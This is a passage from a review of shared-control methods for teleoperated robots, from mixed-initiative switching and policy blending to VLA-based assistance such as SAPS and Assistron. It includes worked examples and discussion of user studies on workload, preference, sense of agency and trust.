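Workload scores fell by about 10 points from HI to MI control and by almost 15 from HI to RI. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to the work of deciding when to switch. With HI control, the operator has to notice a problem, judge whether the other driver would do better and press the button, possibly while doing something else. With RI control, the operator doesn't make that decision, and with MI control, the operator still can but knows that the software may step in. Drawing on a model of attention from aviation research, they argue that reducing this work leaves people with more attention for the driving and the cards.

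The earlier HI experiment partly fits this explanation. Operators rated HI control as more work than autonomy, where they had no switching decisions to make. However, HI control also involved more manual driving, which may have caused the extra workload.

The number of switches in the EMICS trial fits the explanation less well. Operators started about 12 switches per MI trial, compared with 10 per HI trial, so they did not leave the decisions to the software. People who switched often with HI control also did so with MI control, with a correlation of 0.85. With MI control, they may have worried less about missing a problem. In informal conversations, most participants said they trusted EMICS to take over if necessary. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

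Familiarity probably lowered the scores too. RI control received an average rating of 28.9, even though the operators drove by hand for half of the trial. Seven months earlier, the larger group had rated pure autonomy at 35.2. A mode with so much manual driving would be unlikely to be easier than one with almost none, unless the whole task had become easier. Alternatively, people may have found pure autonomy frustrating when the noise stopped the robot.

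### The effect on situational awareness

More recent evidence supports the finding that robot-initiative (RI) control can be efficient. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared it with human-initiative (HI) control in a simulated office. Operators either drove the robot themselves or monitored it from a distance while it drove, and they also had a secondary task. RI control made them more efficient and reduced their workload, but HI control gave them better situational awareness, meaning a better sense of where the robot was and what was happening around it.

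The EMICS simulation trial did not measure situational awareness, so it could not have detected this cost. Chiou and colleagues suggested that MI control may have outperformed RI control because having to think about switching kept the operators engaged. The 2025 experiment did not include MI control, so it cannot settle whether giving operators a button to switch control is enough to keep them aware of what the robot is doing. This awareness matters because a switcher like EMICS returns control to the operator when the software is driving badly. An operator who has stopped following the robot would then have to work out where it is and what has gone wrong before they could help.

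## How does a robot blend its commands with the operator's?

In shared control, the software computes its own command at each step, and the robot combines it with the operator's. Much of the research uses robot arms, which are awkward to steer because a joystick moves in only two or three directions, while an arm may have six or seven joints.

### The policy-blending formula

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe shared control as "policy blending". The software predicts the operator's goal and calculates a command $P$ that would move the robot towards it. If the operator's command is $U$, the robot executes

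$$(1 - \alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here $\alpha$ is the software's share of the control, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the smoothing factor in EMICS. When $\alpha$ is 0, the robot is in teleoperation, and when it is 1, the software drives. A system that uses only 0 and 1 has traded control. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older methods also fit the formula. For example, a system that steers the operator away from obstacles with a simulated repelling force is a blend with a constant $\alpha$.

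They argue that $\alpha$ should depend on how confident the software is in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence assumes that a predicted goal is more likely to be right the closer it gets:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With timid arbitration, $\alpha$ rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the operator always has some influence. With aggressive arbitration, the software takes over completely once confidence passes a threshold.

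Suppose a gripper is 20 cm from both a box straight ahead and a bottle ahead and to the left. The operator wants the box and commands 10 cm/s forward, but the joystick slips and adds 2 cm/s to the right. If $D$ is 50 cm, the confidence for each object is 0.6. Let $\alpha$ equal the confidence.

| Predicted goal | Software's command | What the gripper does |
|---|---|---|
| Box (right) | 10 cm/s forward | 10 cm/s forward, 0.8 cm/s to the right |
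| Bottle (wrong) | 6 cm/s forward, 8 cm/s to the left | 7.6 cm/s forward, 4 cm/s to the left |

The blend removes more than half of the slip when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the gripper drifts left even though the operator is pushing slightly right. The operator would have to push right at 12 cm/s to keep it moving straight ahead. A timid rule that capped $\alpha$ at 0.3 would reduce this to about 3.4 cm/s. Under an aggressive rule with $\alpha = 1$, the push would have no direct effect.

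The operator can still recover if pushing back lowers the software's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa tracked the operator's body with a camera and treated the pose of the arm as the command. When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved their arms the other way, the software's confidence fell, and the robot followed them again. This would be harder with a joystick, which gives only a direction and a speed. If confidence depended only on the gripper's distance from the bottle, it would keep rising as the software moved the gripper closer.

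The two commands can also cancel out, leaving the robot still, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and they are equal and opposite. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a different command from the operator will get the robot moving, except in extreme cases such as software that cancels every possible command. The operator may still have to steer the robot in an unwanted direction first.

### Inferring the goal from the path so far

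The simplest way to predict the goal is to pick the object nearest to the operator's current command. This ignores where the operator came from, which is often the best clue. Bayes' rule takes the whole path into account:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

$P(G)$ is the probability of goal $G$ before the operator moves, and $P(\xi \mid G)$ is how likely the path so far, $\xi$, would be if $G$ were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people roughly minimize some cost, such as the distance travelled. In a simplified version, the software measures how much longer it is to reach the goal through the current position than to go there directly from the start. A goal becomes exponentially less likely as this detour grows.

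Suppose a box is 40 cm straight ahead and a bottle is 30 cm away, diagonally to the left. Both are equally likely goals at first, and each 2 cm of detour divides a goal's likelihood by $e$, or about 2.72. The operator moves straight towards the box.

| Distance moved | Detour if the goal is the box | Detour if the goal is the bottle | Probability of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 50% |
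| 10 cm | 0 cm | 4 cm | 88% |
| 20 cm | 0 cm | 11.3 cm | 99.6% |

The nearest-object rule would keep predicting the bottle until the gripper had moved about 19 cm. If the operator had chosen the bottle 80% of the time in the past, the probability of the box after 10 cm would be only 65%.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on recordings of eight people reaching for the farther of two objects. The path-based method, which used squared speed instead of distance as the cost, identified the right object significantly more of the time. The setup favoured this method, since the nearest-object rule would usually be right if people wanted the nearer object, but it still did better after a rough allowance for this. Prediction was also easier with timid assistance, because people steered less precisely when the robot did more of the work. Some people also moved the robot one joint at a time,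 which makes their goal harder to predict with software that assumes short, smooth paths.

### Measuring agreement by the angle between commands

Another clue is whether the two commands point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{U \cdot P}{\lVert U \rVert\, \lVert P \rVert}$$

The measure of agreement between two commands is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, credit Jain and Argall with using this measure in 2018 to infer an operator's intent. Jain and Argall's robot was an assistive arm that people controlled with a joystick or by sipping and puffing on a tube. Farhadi and colleagues describe its blending as based on confidence in the inferred intent.

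In the example of the slipping joystick, the operator's command points 11 degrees away from the path to the box (a cosine of 0.98) and 64 degrees away from the path to the bottle (a cosine of 0.43). The operator's direction therefore favours the box, even though the objects are equally close.

A low cosine shows that the operator and the software disagree, but not what they disagree about. They may be heading for the same goal by different routes.

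### Why averaging two safe commands can cause a collision

Suppose a pillar is straight ahead of the robot. The operator steers 30 degrees left to go around it, and the software steers 30 degrees right. Both routes are safe, but with equal weights and speeds, averaging the two commands drives the robot straight into the pillar. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would turn the robot only about 6 degrees to the right, which might not be enough to miss the pillar.

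Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, uses this kind of failure to argue against averaging in general. He proved that a weighted average is a special case of a broader probabilistic method and results from two restrictive assumptions: that the operator's command is the only thing the operator might do, and that the software has only one plan. If the software has kept only the right-hand route, no weighting will produce a sensible left-hand route except one that ignores the software.

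Trautman's alternative is to choose among whole paths, considering the operator, the robot and any moving obstacles together. In simplified notation, let $h$ be the path the operator wants, $r$ the robot's path and $e$ the paths of people nearby. The software looks for the combination with the highest value of

$$\psi(h, r)\; p(h)\; p(r, e)$$

The first term is high when the robot's path is close to the operator's. The second is how likely the operator is to want path $h$, given their commands. The third is high when the robot moves efficiently and keeps clear of other people, allowing for the fact that they may step aside. The robot then follows $r$ from the best combination.

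Suppose that, at the pillar, the software estimates a 70% chance that the operator wants to go left. It scores its right-hand route 0.55 and its left-hand route 0.45, because the right is slightly shorter. Suppose also that the agreement term is 1 if the operator and the software go the same way and 0.1 if they don't.

| Operator's path | Robot's path | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.315 |
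| Right | Right | 0.3 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.165 |
| Left | Right | 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.039 |
| Right | Left | 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The robot goes left. It gives up its slightly better route because its second choice suits the operator and is nearly as good.

A simpler fix would be to keep averaging but ignore any command that would cause a collision. Trautman (2016) objects in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that this can block an operator who has information the robot lacks. In his example, a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming and steers towards the crowd, expecting it to clear. The safeguard rejects the command and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where people walking to the lift trap it. With joint planning, the software would still have given a route through the crowd a low but nonzero probability, and the operator's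 command would have led it to choose that route.

This is a thought experiment, and its result depends on the software having given that route some probability. If the software had ruled the route out, joint planning would also have ignored the operator. Trautman presents ignoring the operator as an advantage in another example, in which a startled driver jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. His proof shows that joint planning is optimal according to the model, which may be wrong about the operator or the crowd.

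Another solution is to leave such choices to the operator. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained an arbitration rule with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The rule gives the operator more control at decision points, such as when there are two ways around an obstacle or two possible goals. At the pillar, the software would reduce its own share of control because it has two good options.

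### Helping before the goal is certain

Policy blending usually starts by picking the most likely goal. While the software is unsure of the goal, it must either help very little or risk helping with the wrong thing. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this choice by keeping every goal under consideration. It models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of acting step by step when part of the situation, in this case the operator's goal, is hidden.

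Solving such a problem exactly usually takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization simplifies it by assuming that the goal will become known after the next action. For each action $a$, the software calculates $Q_G(a)$, the total cost of taking that action and then proceeding as well as possible to goal $G$. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost, weighted by the probability of each goal:

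$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_G P(G)\, Q_G(a)$$

The table gives some illustrative costs for a gripper that could be heading for a box or a bottle.

| Next action | Cost if the goal is the box | Cost if the goal is the bottle | Average cost at 60% box | Average cost at 95% box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the box | 20 | 34 | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Move towards the bottle | 34 | 20 | 28.4 | 33.3 |
| Move forward between them | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

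When the box is only 60% likely to be the operator's target, the robot moves forward between the two objects, which makes progress toward both. It heads straight for the box once the probability passes about 86%.

When the robot moves between the objects, the software is averaging costs, not commands. If a pillar stood between the box and the bottle, moving forward would have a high cost for both goals, and the robot would choose another action. The drawback of the simplification is that the robot never acts just to find out what the operator wants, because the software assumes the goal will become known anyway.

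### SAPS

All of these methods need a list of possible goals or a planner that can generate sensible paths. Newer systems get the software's command from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train VLA models on large collections of robot data, so an operator can ask for something like "put the grape in the drawer" even if nobody programmed that goal.

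Zhou and colleagues' SAPS, short for Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering, applies the policy-blending formula to the movements of an existing VLA model called π0.5. It doesn't retrain the model or change how it works. When the operator isn't touching the controls, the model has full control. When the operator gives a command, SAPS uses one of three rules:

- **Takeover:** The operator's command replaces the model's ($\alpha = 0$). This is traded control, with the operator deciding when to step in.
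- **Equal blending:** Each command counts for half ($\alpha = 0.5$).
- **Cosine:** The model's share depends on how closely the two commands agree, using $\alpha = 1/(1 + e^{-6\cos\theta})$.

Fourteen people tried SAPS on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. They did not know which method they were using.

| | Model alone | Teleoperation | Cosine | Equal blending | Takeover |
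|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Time with operator input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), simulation | – | 49.0 | 31.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), real arm | – | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules succeeded significantly more often than teleoperation. Takeover, which involves no blending, did best, so the experiment is better evidence for combining a person with a VLA model than for averaging their commands. In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that equal blending increased workload because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two commands would largely have cancelled out.

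The cosine rule solves that problem but gives operators little control when they partly disagree with the software. In the earlier example, where the software heads for the bottle and the operator's command is 64 degrees away, the rule would give the software 93% of the control. Operators get half only when the two commands are at right angles, and nearly all of it when they push directly backwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that cosine and equal blending can steer an object into an obstacle when the operator's and model's commands lead around different sides of it. With the cosine rule, they advise operators to push back the way the robot came.

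The time limits probably made teleoperation look worse than it is. People had 50 seconds for each task on the real arm, and even successful teleoperation trials took 42 seconds on average. In a separate simulated test, tripling the time limit raised the success rate of teleoperation on individual steps from 47% to 87%. The cosine rule reached 95% with the standard limit, but the model reached 91% alone.

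Expert operators gained less in success rate. Across ten simulated tasks with altered objects or instructions, the model alone succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 93–97% for the three SAPS rules and 99% for teleoperation. The main benefit was speed. Successful SAPS trials took 11–13 seconds, compared with 46 for teleoperation, and needed operator input for at most 30% of the steps. On three real-world tasks, an expert succeeded every time with teleoperation, and averaged 98% with the cosine rule and 93% with equal blending.

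Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced in using robot arms. SAPS reduced his task times by about 16% on the real arm without changing his success rate. He still preferred teleoperation and rated it as less work on the real arm.

### Assistron

In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the same VLA model but blend the commands while the model is still generating its movement. They observed that the model often interprets an instruction correctly and reaches the right area, then fails when it has to grasp, insert or release something. Assistron therefore lets the model make the large movements and requests the operator's help with contact.

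Assistron stops the model from moving the gripper and alerts the operator when the model is about to open or close the gripper and a small neural network estimates, from images taken by a camera on the robot's wrist, that the gripper is about to interact with an object. The alert appears on the screen and as vibration in the joystick. The small network was right about 81% of individual images, and requiring both signs reduces false alarms. The operator can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

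Assistron treats the operator's command $u$ as an imprecise measurement of the movement $a$ that they want:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the range of movements the VLA model might produce, and $p(u \mid a)$ is how likely the command would be if the operator wanted movement $a$. The model normally generates a movement by refining random numbers in small steps. Assistron nudges each step towards the operator's command, more strongly if the designers have set a low uncertainty for joystick commands. This follows the probabilistic approach to shared control in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), an earlier system for navigation.

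Combining the model's prediction with the operator's command using Bayes' rule can avoid the averaging failure. Suppose the model is equally likely to move about 10 cm left or 10 cm right around an obstacle, give or take 1 cm, and the operator's command is 4 cm left, give or take 5 cm. The left-hand movement then becomes about 96% likely, and its centre shifts only slightly, to 9.8 cm left. With equal blending, if the model had chosen right, the result would have been 3 cm right, which could hit the obstacle. Assistron uses approximations to run quickly enough, so its results won't match this calculation exactly.

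Song and colleagues asked 17 novices to rearrange a table to match a picture within seven minutes. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in separate cups. The robot did not have the picture, so people had to give it spoken instructions as well as joystick commands.

| | Model with spoken instructions | Joystick only | Assistron |
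|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the five subtasks completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | Ran out of time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s |
| Share of time with operator input | Not reported | 100% | 56.5% |

Assistron was much more successful than the model alone but slightly slower and less successful than the joystick. But with Assistron, people spent about 183 seconds talking or using the joystick, 40% less than with the joystick alone, and reported significantly less mental and physical effort. They trusted Assistron less than the joystick, and rated it as quicker even though it took longer.

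Song and colleagues separately compared ways of blending commands in the task of putting the grape in the drawer. Their method moved the arm along significantly shorter paths than a weighted average or direct control. It was also significantly faster than direct control, but they do not report a significant time difference between their method and the weighted average.

### Wrong predictions without a list of goals

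If the software predicts the operator's goal from a fixed list, a wrong prediction sends the robot toward the wrong item, such as the bottle instead of the box. If the operator wants a cup that isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between the box and the bottle, so the software can assign a high probability to whichever better fits the operator's movements, even if neither fits well. One safeguard is to give the operator full control when no listed goal explains their commands well.

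A VLA model's mistakes are harder to describe as choosing the wrong goal. In one Assistron trial, the robot picked up a pen, lost sight of the red cup and tried to drop the pen in the wrong place. In another case, the operator had opened the drawer and asked for the grape, but the arm stayed at the drawer until the operator steered it away. The model then moved the arm toward the grape. The instruction was right both times, and the operator had to recognize the problem from the robot's movements.

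Correcting the robot is harder when the operator wants a movement that the model would almost never produce. Assistron combines the operator's command with the model's likely movements, so a good correction can conflict with all of those movements. Song and colleagues suggest detecting these cases and switching to teleoperation. The takeover rule in SAPS already lets the operator override the model completely, but only while the operator keeps giving commands.

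In both systems, letting go of the joystick normally returns control to the model. If an operator lets go to work out why the arm is heading for the wrong cup, the arm may therefore keep moving towards it.

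## Do people perform better with shared control, and do they prefer it?

People often finish a task sooner with shared control than with teleoperation if the software has a list of the possible goals and starts helping early. However, they don't always prefer it. In several studies, people rated a slower or more tiring method at least as highly as the one that performed best, so researchers need to measure performance and preference separately.

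### Early help and late help

Dragan and Srinivasa tested policy blending on users in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Javdani, Admoni and colleagues cite that study in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) as evidence that assistance makes people more efficient, and that people are more satisfied when they finish sooner, even if they give up some control. Javdani and colleagues then compared policy blending with hindsight optimization, which can help before the user's goal is clear.

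In their first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with each method. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (*p* = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (*p* = 0.021). No trials with unassisted teleoperation were recorded, so the experiment does not show whether either method was better than no help.

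The second experiment did include teleoperation. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 to position a fork, held by a robot arm, above one of three pieces of food. The joystick controlled two of the arm's movements at a time, and people pressed a button to switch between three pairs. They did five trials with each of four methods, without knowing which was which. The table compares each method with teleoperation, using data from the 22 people who understood the task.

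| | Success | Time | Joystick movement | Feeling of control | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blending | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less | Lower | No significant difference |
| Hindsight optimization | Higher | Faster | Less | Lower | No significant difference |
| Full autonomy | No significant difference | Faster | Less | Lower | No significant difference |

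Policy blending failed to save time mainly because it helped too late. The software's confidence about the goal was too low for 69% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to get high enough for it to help. By then, people had already turned the fork to point downwards, which was the hardest part. Hindsight optimization started turning the fork immediately, since it had to point downwards for every piece of food. With this method, 8 of the 22 people never had to press the button.

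Full autonomy was the fastest method but had a slightly lower success rate than hindsight optimization, although the difference was not significant. Javdani and colleagues think people improved the robot's aim by correcting small errors in its estimate of where the food was. Making these corrections could be difficult because the software kept moving the fork back to the wrong place.

More recent work also suggests that early help is valuable. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use joystick movements and an eye tracker to estimate which of six items the operator wants. Their software measures its uncertainty with normalized entropy:

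$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \log b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $b_i$ is the probability that the operator wants item $i$. The result is 1 when every item is equally likely and 0 when the software is certain. The software then chooses a movement by giving weight $\hat{H}$ to following the operator's command and weight $1 - \hat{H}$ to moving towards the likely items. For example, if one item is 90% likely and the other five are 2% likely each, $\hat{H}$ is about 0.27, so moving towards the likely items gets about 73% of the weight.

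Genua and colleagues asked 20 people to pick three items from a storage box in a set order, using a game controller and a video feed. Each person did this twice with each of three methods. One method used the distance to each item to decide how to help. In another, the operator stayed in control until the gripper was near the right item, and then the software, which was given the right item in advance, finished the approach.

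| Average | Entropy | Help near a known goal | Help based on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| "I felt I was in control of the robot" (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |
| "The robot understood my intentions" (1–7) | 6.35 | 6.10 | 3.00 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.95 | 2.85 | 4.15 |

The entropy method was significantly faster than both of the others, even though one of them was given the goal from the start. Having the goal was of limited use to that method because it did not assist until the gripper was close. But this experiment had no teleoperation condition either, so it shows only that some forms of shared control are much better than others. The designers of the distance method had not published its settings, so Genua and colleagues chose their own, and different settings might have worked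 better.

### Correcting small errors

The software can also improve performance without taking over the main movement. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), Sha, Wang and colleagues describe a "copilot" that adds a small correction to each of the operator's commands. The copilot learned these corrections by trial and error in simulation. To simulate the operator, the researchers used snippets from less than five minutes of real teleoperation.

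Twelve novices and four experienced operators tested the copilot on three assembly tasks with gaps of less than a millimetre between the parts. The novices either fitted a gear or inserted a peg, and the experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Everyone alternated between teleoperation and the copilot. The copilot increased the success rate in all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and generally saved time. People also reported less workload and more satisfaction with the copilot.

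The nut result comes from only 20 trials with each method. If the 30% means percentage points, that is six more successes. Participants also knew when the copilot was on and had read that it would correct their errors, which may have improved their ratings. Participants in the feeding experiment did not know how the methods differed.

Skilled operators may have less to gain. When Sha and colleagues paired the copilot with a simulated expert, average progress fell from 99% to 93% on the peg task but rose from 61% to 74% on the nut task.

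The copilot also made the operators' movements more useful for training robots. Sha and colleagues trained one robot on recordings of people using the copilot and another on recordings of teleoperation. When both sets came from the same number of attempts, the first robot inserted the gear in 11 of 20 tries and the second in 1. When both sets contained the same number of successful recordings, the first robot succeeded 9 times and the second never did. The copilot seems to have made people's successful movements more consistent, as well as helping them succeed more often.

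### When people welcome help

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) write in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* that Dragan and Srinivasa's results suggested people's preference for aggressive or timid help depended on whether the software predicted their goal correctly and how complex the task seemed. People tended to favour more help with difficult tasks, even though it gave them less control.

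The two experiments by Javdani and colleagues broadly fit this pattern. In the grasping task, which was fairly easy by hand, people recognized that hindsight optimization was quicker but felt significantly less in control. On whether they would like to use each method, they rated hindsight optimization 4.1 out of 7 on average and blending 4.9, but the difference was not significant. One person who had become faster with hindsight optimization said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, people liked hindsight optimization significantly more than blending. Difficulty may not be the only reason, since blending helped them so little there.

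Recordings of the grasping task suggest why people disagreed about the same software. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and used the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed the joystick against the robot's motion, perhaps because it was not moving the way they wanted. One person who preferred blending was still faster with hindsight optimization, so a robot can get someone to the right goal sooner and still annoy them by taking a different route.

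People like help less when it moves the robot towards the wrong goal. In the experiment by Genua and colleagues, the items were close together, and the distance method could pull the gripper towards one the operator did not want. Participants often described the method as abrupt and unintuitive, and rated it about 3 out of 7 for control and understanding. The method's slowness may also have lowered these ratings.

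In the feeding experiment, the fully autonomous robot chose the piece of food without asking. One person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked teleoperation above full autonomy even though teleoperation was slower and took more work, but the difference in ranking was not significant. This result is weak evidence of how people would feel about a fully autonomous robot that chose the piece they wanted.

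People also judged the software's mistakes more harshly than their own. Eight people had at least one failure with full autonomy, and five of them criticized the algorithm. Nineteen had at least one failure with teleoperation, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said the system seemed "off", or blamed the joystick or their view of the food. With the two shared methods, people did not blame the system for errors such as poor alignment. Having some control may make people more forgiving, although these were voluntary comments from a small group.

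Correct predictions may allow the software to do more without making people feel less in control. On a scale from 0 to 1, Genua and colleagues calculated an average autonomy of 0.68 for their entropy method and 0.23 for the method that waited until the gripper was near the goal. People felt about equally in control with both. They also gave the two methods similar ratings for workload and responsiveness, even though the entropy method was more than twice as fast. However, most ratings for the slower method were close to the best possible score, so the entropy method had little room to improve on them.

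### What people with disabilities prefer

Studies of disabled users do not clearly show that people who have difficulty moving their arms want the most help from a robot. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm over three weeks, with either teleoperation or full autonomy. Collier and colleagues report that full autonomy took significantly less effort, but that average satisfaction at the end was higher with teleoperation.

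Javdani and colleagues add that the two methods took about the same time, so full autonomy spared people effort but did not finish the task sooner. Participants might have been more willing to give up control to a faster robot. The study compared only the two extremes, so it does not show how participants would have felt about sharing control.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about robot-assisted feeding. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control. The summary does not include how strong this preference was or whether it varied with the severity of people's impairments, so it is weak evidence against giving a particular person more help. The man with quadriplegia who tried SAPS also preferred teleoperation, but he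 may have needed less help than most because he had experience with robot arms.

Letting people choose how much help they get does not necessarily lead to the best performance. Collier and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, in which participants customized the arbitration rule themselves. Participants chose rules that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. The performance measures may have left out something they cared about.

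### Sense of agency

Those measures leave out the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. A common explanation is the comparator model, in which people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. If a robot turns left when its operator steers right, the operator should therefore feel less like they caused the turn, even if left is the better way to go.

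Collier and colleagues tested this with 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The robot moved only while they pushed the joystick, and mostly at the speed they chose. The software affected only the direction, contributing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the command, with the rest coming from the participant. Participants did not know how much it contributed. After each of these trials, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw".

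Ratings of agency fell as the software's share of control rose, mostly between 25% and 75%. The drops from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75% were significant, but the differences between 0% and 25% and between 75% and 100% were not. A small amount of help may therefore reduce people's sense of agency only slightly, but it also brought less benefit, since the gripper tended to take longer paths at 0% and 25%.

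Across all the trials, the gripper tended to take a longer path when the operator felt a greater sense of agency (correlation 0.52). Collier and colleagues suggest this may be a trade-off between agency and performance. But the amount of help from the software affected both, so the correlation does not show that feeling in control makes people less efficient. The statistical test also treated the 120 trials as independent, although each person did five, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. In some trials where the software helped a lot, the gripper took nearly the shortest path and the operator's sense of agency was still above neutral.

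These exceptions make sense if agency depends on how much the software changes the operator's command. Collier and colleagues propose measuring that change by the angle between the direction the operator pushes and the direction the robot moves. Suppose the operator and the software choose directions 60 degrees apart, at equal speeds.

| Software's share | Angle between the operator's command and the robot's movement |
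|---|---|
| 0% | 0° |
| 25% | 14° |
| 50% | 30° |
| 75% | 46° |
| 100% | 60° |

If the operator and the software choose the same direction, the angle is zero whatever the software's share. Farhadi and colleagues similarly argue that help based on accurate intent inference can feel like an extension of the user's will. In the experiment, larger average angles tended to go with lower agency ratings. Although the software always had the correct target, the directions could still differ, because it headed straight for the object and people did not always push that way.

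The angle may be a better measure of agency in the moment than of what people report afterwards. Psychologists distinguish the immediate *feeling* of agency from a later *judgement* about who caused something. They can study the feeling indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, which people tend to underestimate when they caused the effect. Collier and colleagues designed the angle to capture the feeling, but tested it against a questionnaire, which measures the judgement.

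Automation does not always reduce people's sense of agency. In *Sense of Agency in Continuous Action* (2017), Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew about the assistance. How much agency people feel they lose therefore probably depends on the kind of help they get.

In the second part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues gave the same people a dial to set the software's share of control, and told them that speed did not matter. The tasks were to grasp a thin bottle or lift a golf ball off a tee. The average setting was about 50% in 53.6% of the 192 trials, close to 100% in 20.3%, and zero in 4.7%. The preference for 50% may not mean much, because the dial started there and people never moved it in two-thirds of the trials. But those who wanted something else were much more likely to choose nearly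 full assistance than none, even though it reduced their sense of agency, so people evidently weigh other things besides agency.

### Trust and locus of control

A person's willingness to accept help may also depend on trust and personality. Some of the evidence comes from traded control. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) analysed questionnaires from the practice experiment described earlier, which compared human-initiative and mixed-initiative control.

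After each of the five trials, people rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

| | HI, first trial | HI, fifth trial | MI, first trial | MI, fifth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust in themselves | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
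| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

All three scores rose in both groups, but the increases were statistically significant only in the mixed-initiative group. Chiou and colleagues suggest that operators became familiar with the mixed-initiative system faster because they could see it making decisions. But the increases in the two groups were similar in size, and with ten people in each group, one increase can be significant and a slightly smaller one not. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that mixed-initiative control builds more trust.

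In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported better shared understanding with the robot pressed the switch button less often (correlation −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). Understanding the switcher may have helped them avoid unnecessary switches. Alternatively, people who were doing well may have assumed that they and the robot understood each other.

Chiou and colleagues also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on luck, fate or powerful people (an external locus). It seems plausible that people with a strongly internal locus would be reluctant to let a robot drive.

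In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, participants with a more internal locus of control did not use autonomy significantly less. Sixteen of the 20 participants had a highly internal locus and the other four were average. The software drove for about 80% of the time in the human-initiative group and 77% in the mixed-initiative group. Participants with a more internal locus did trust the robot less in the human-initiative group (correlation −0.67), but not in the mixed-initiative group. The researchers suggest that a robot that can take control itself may seem more like a teammate than a tool. However, they tested many correlations on small groups, so the correlation with trust could easily be due to chance.

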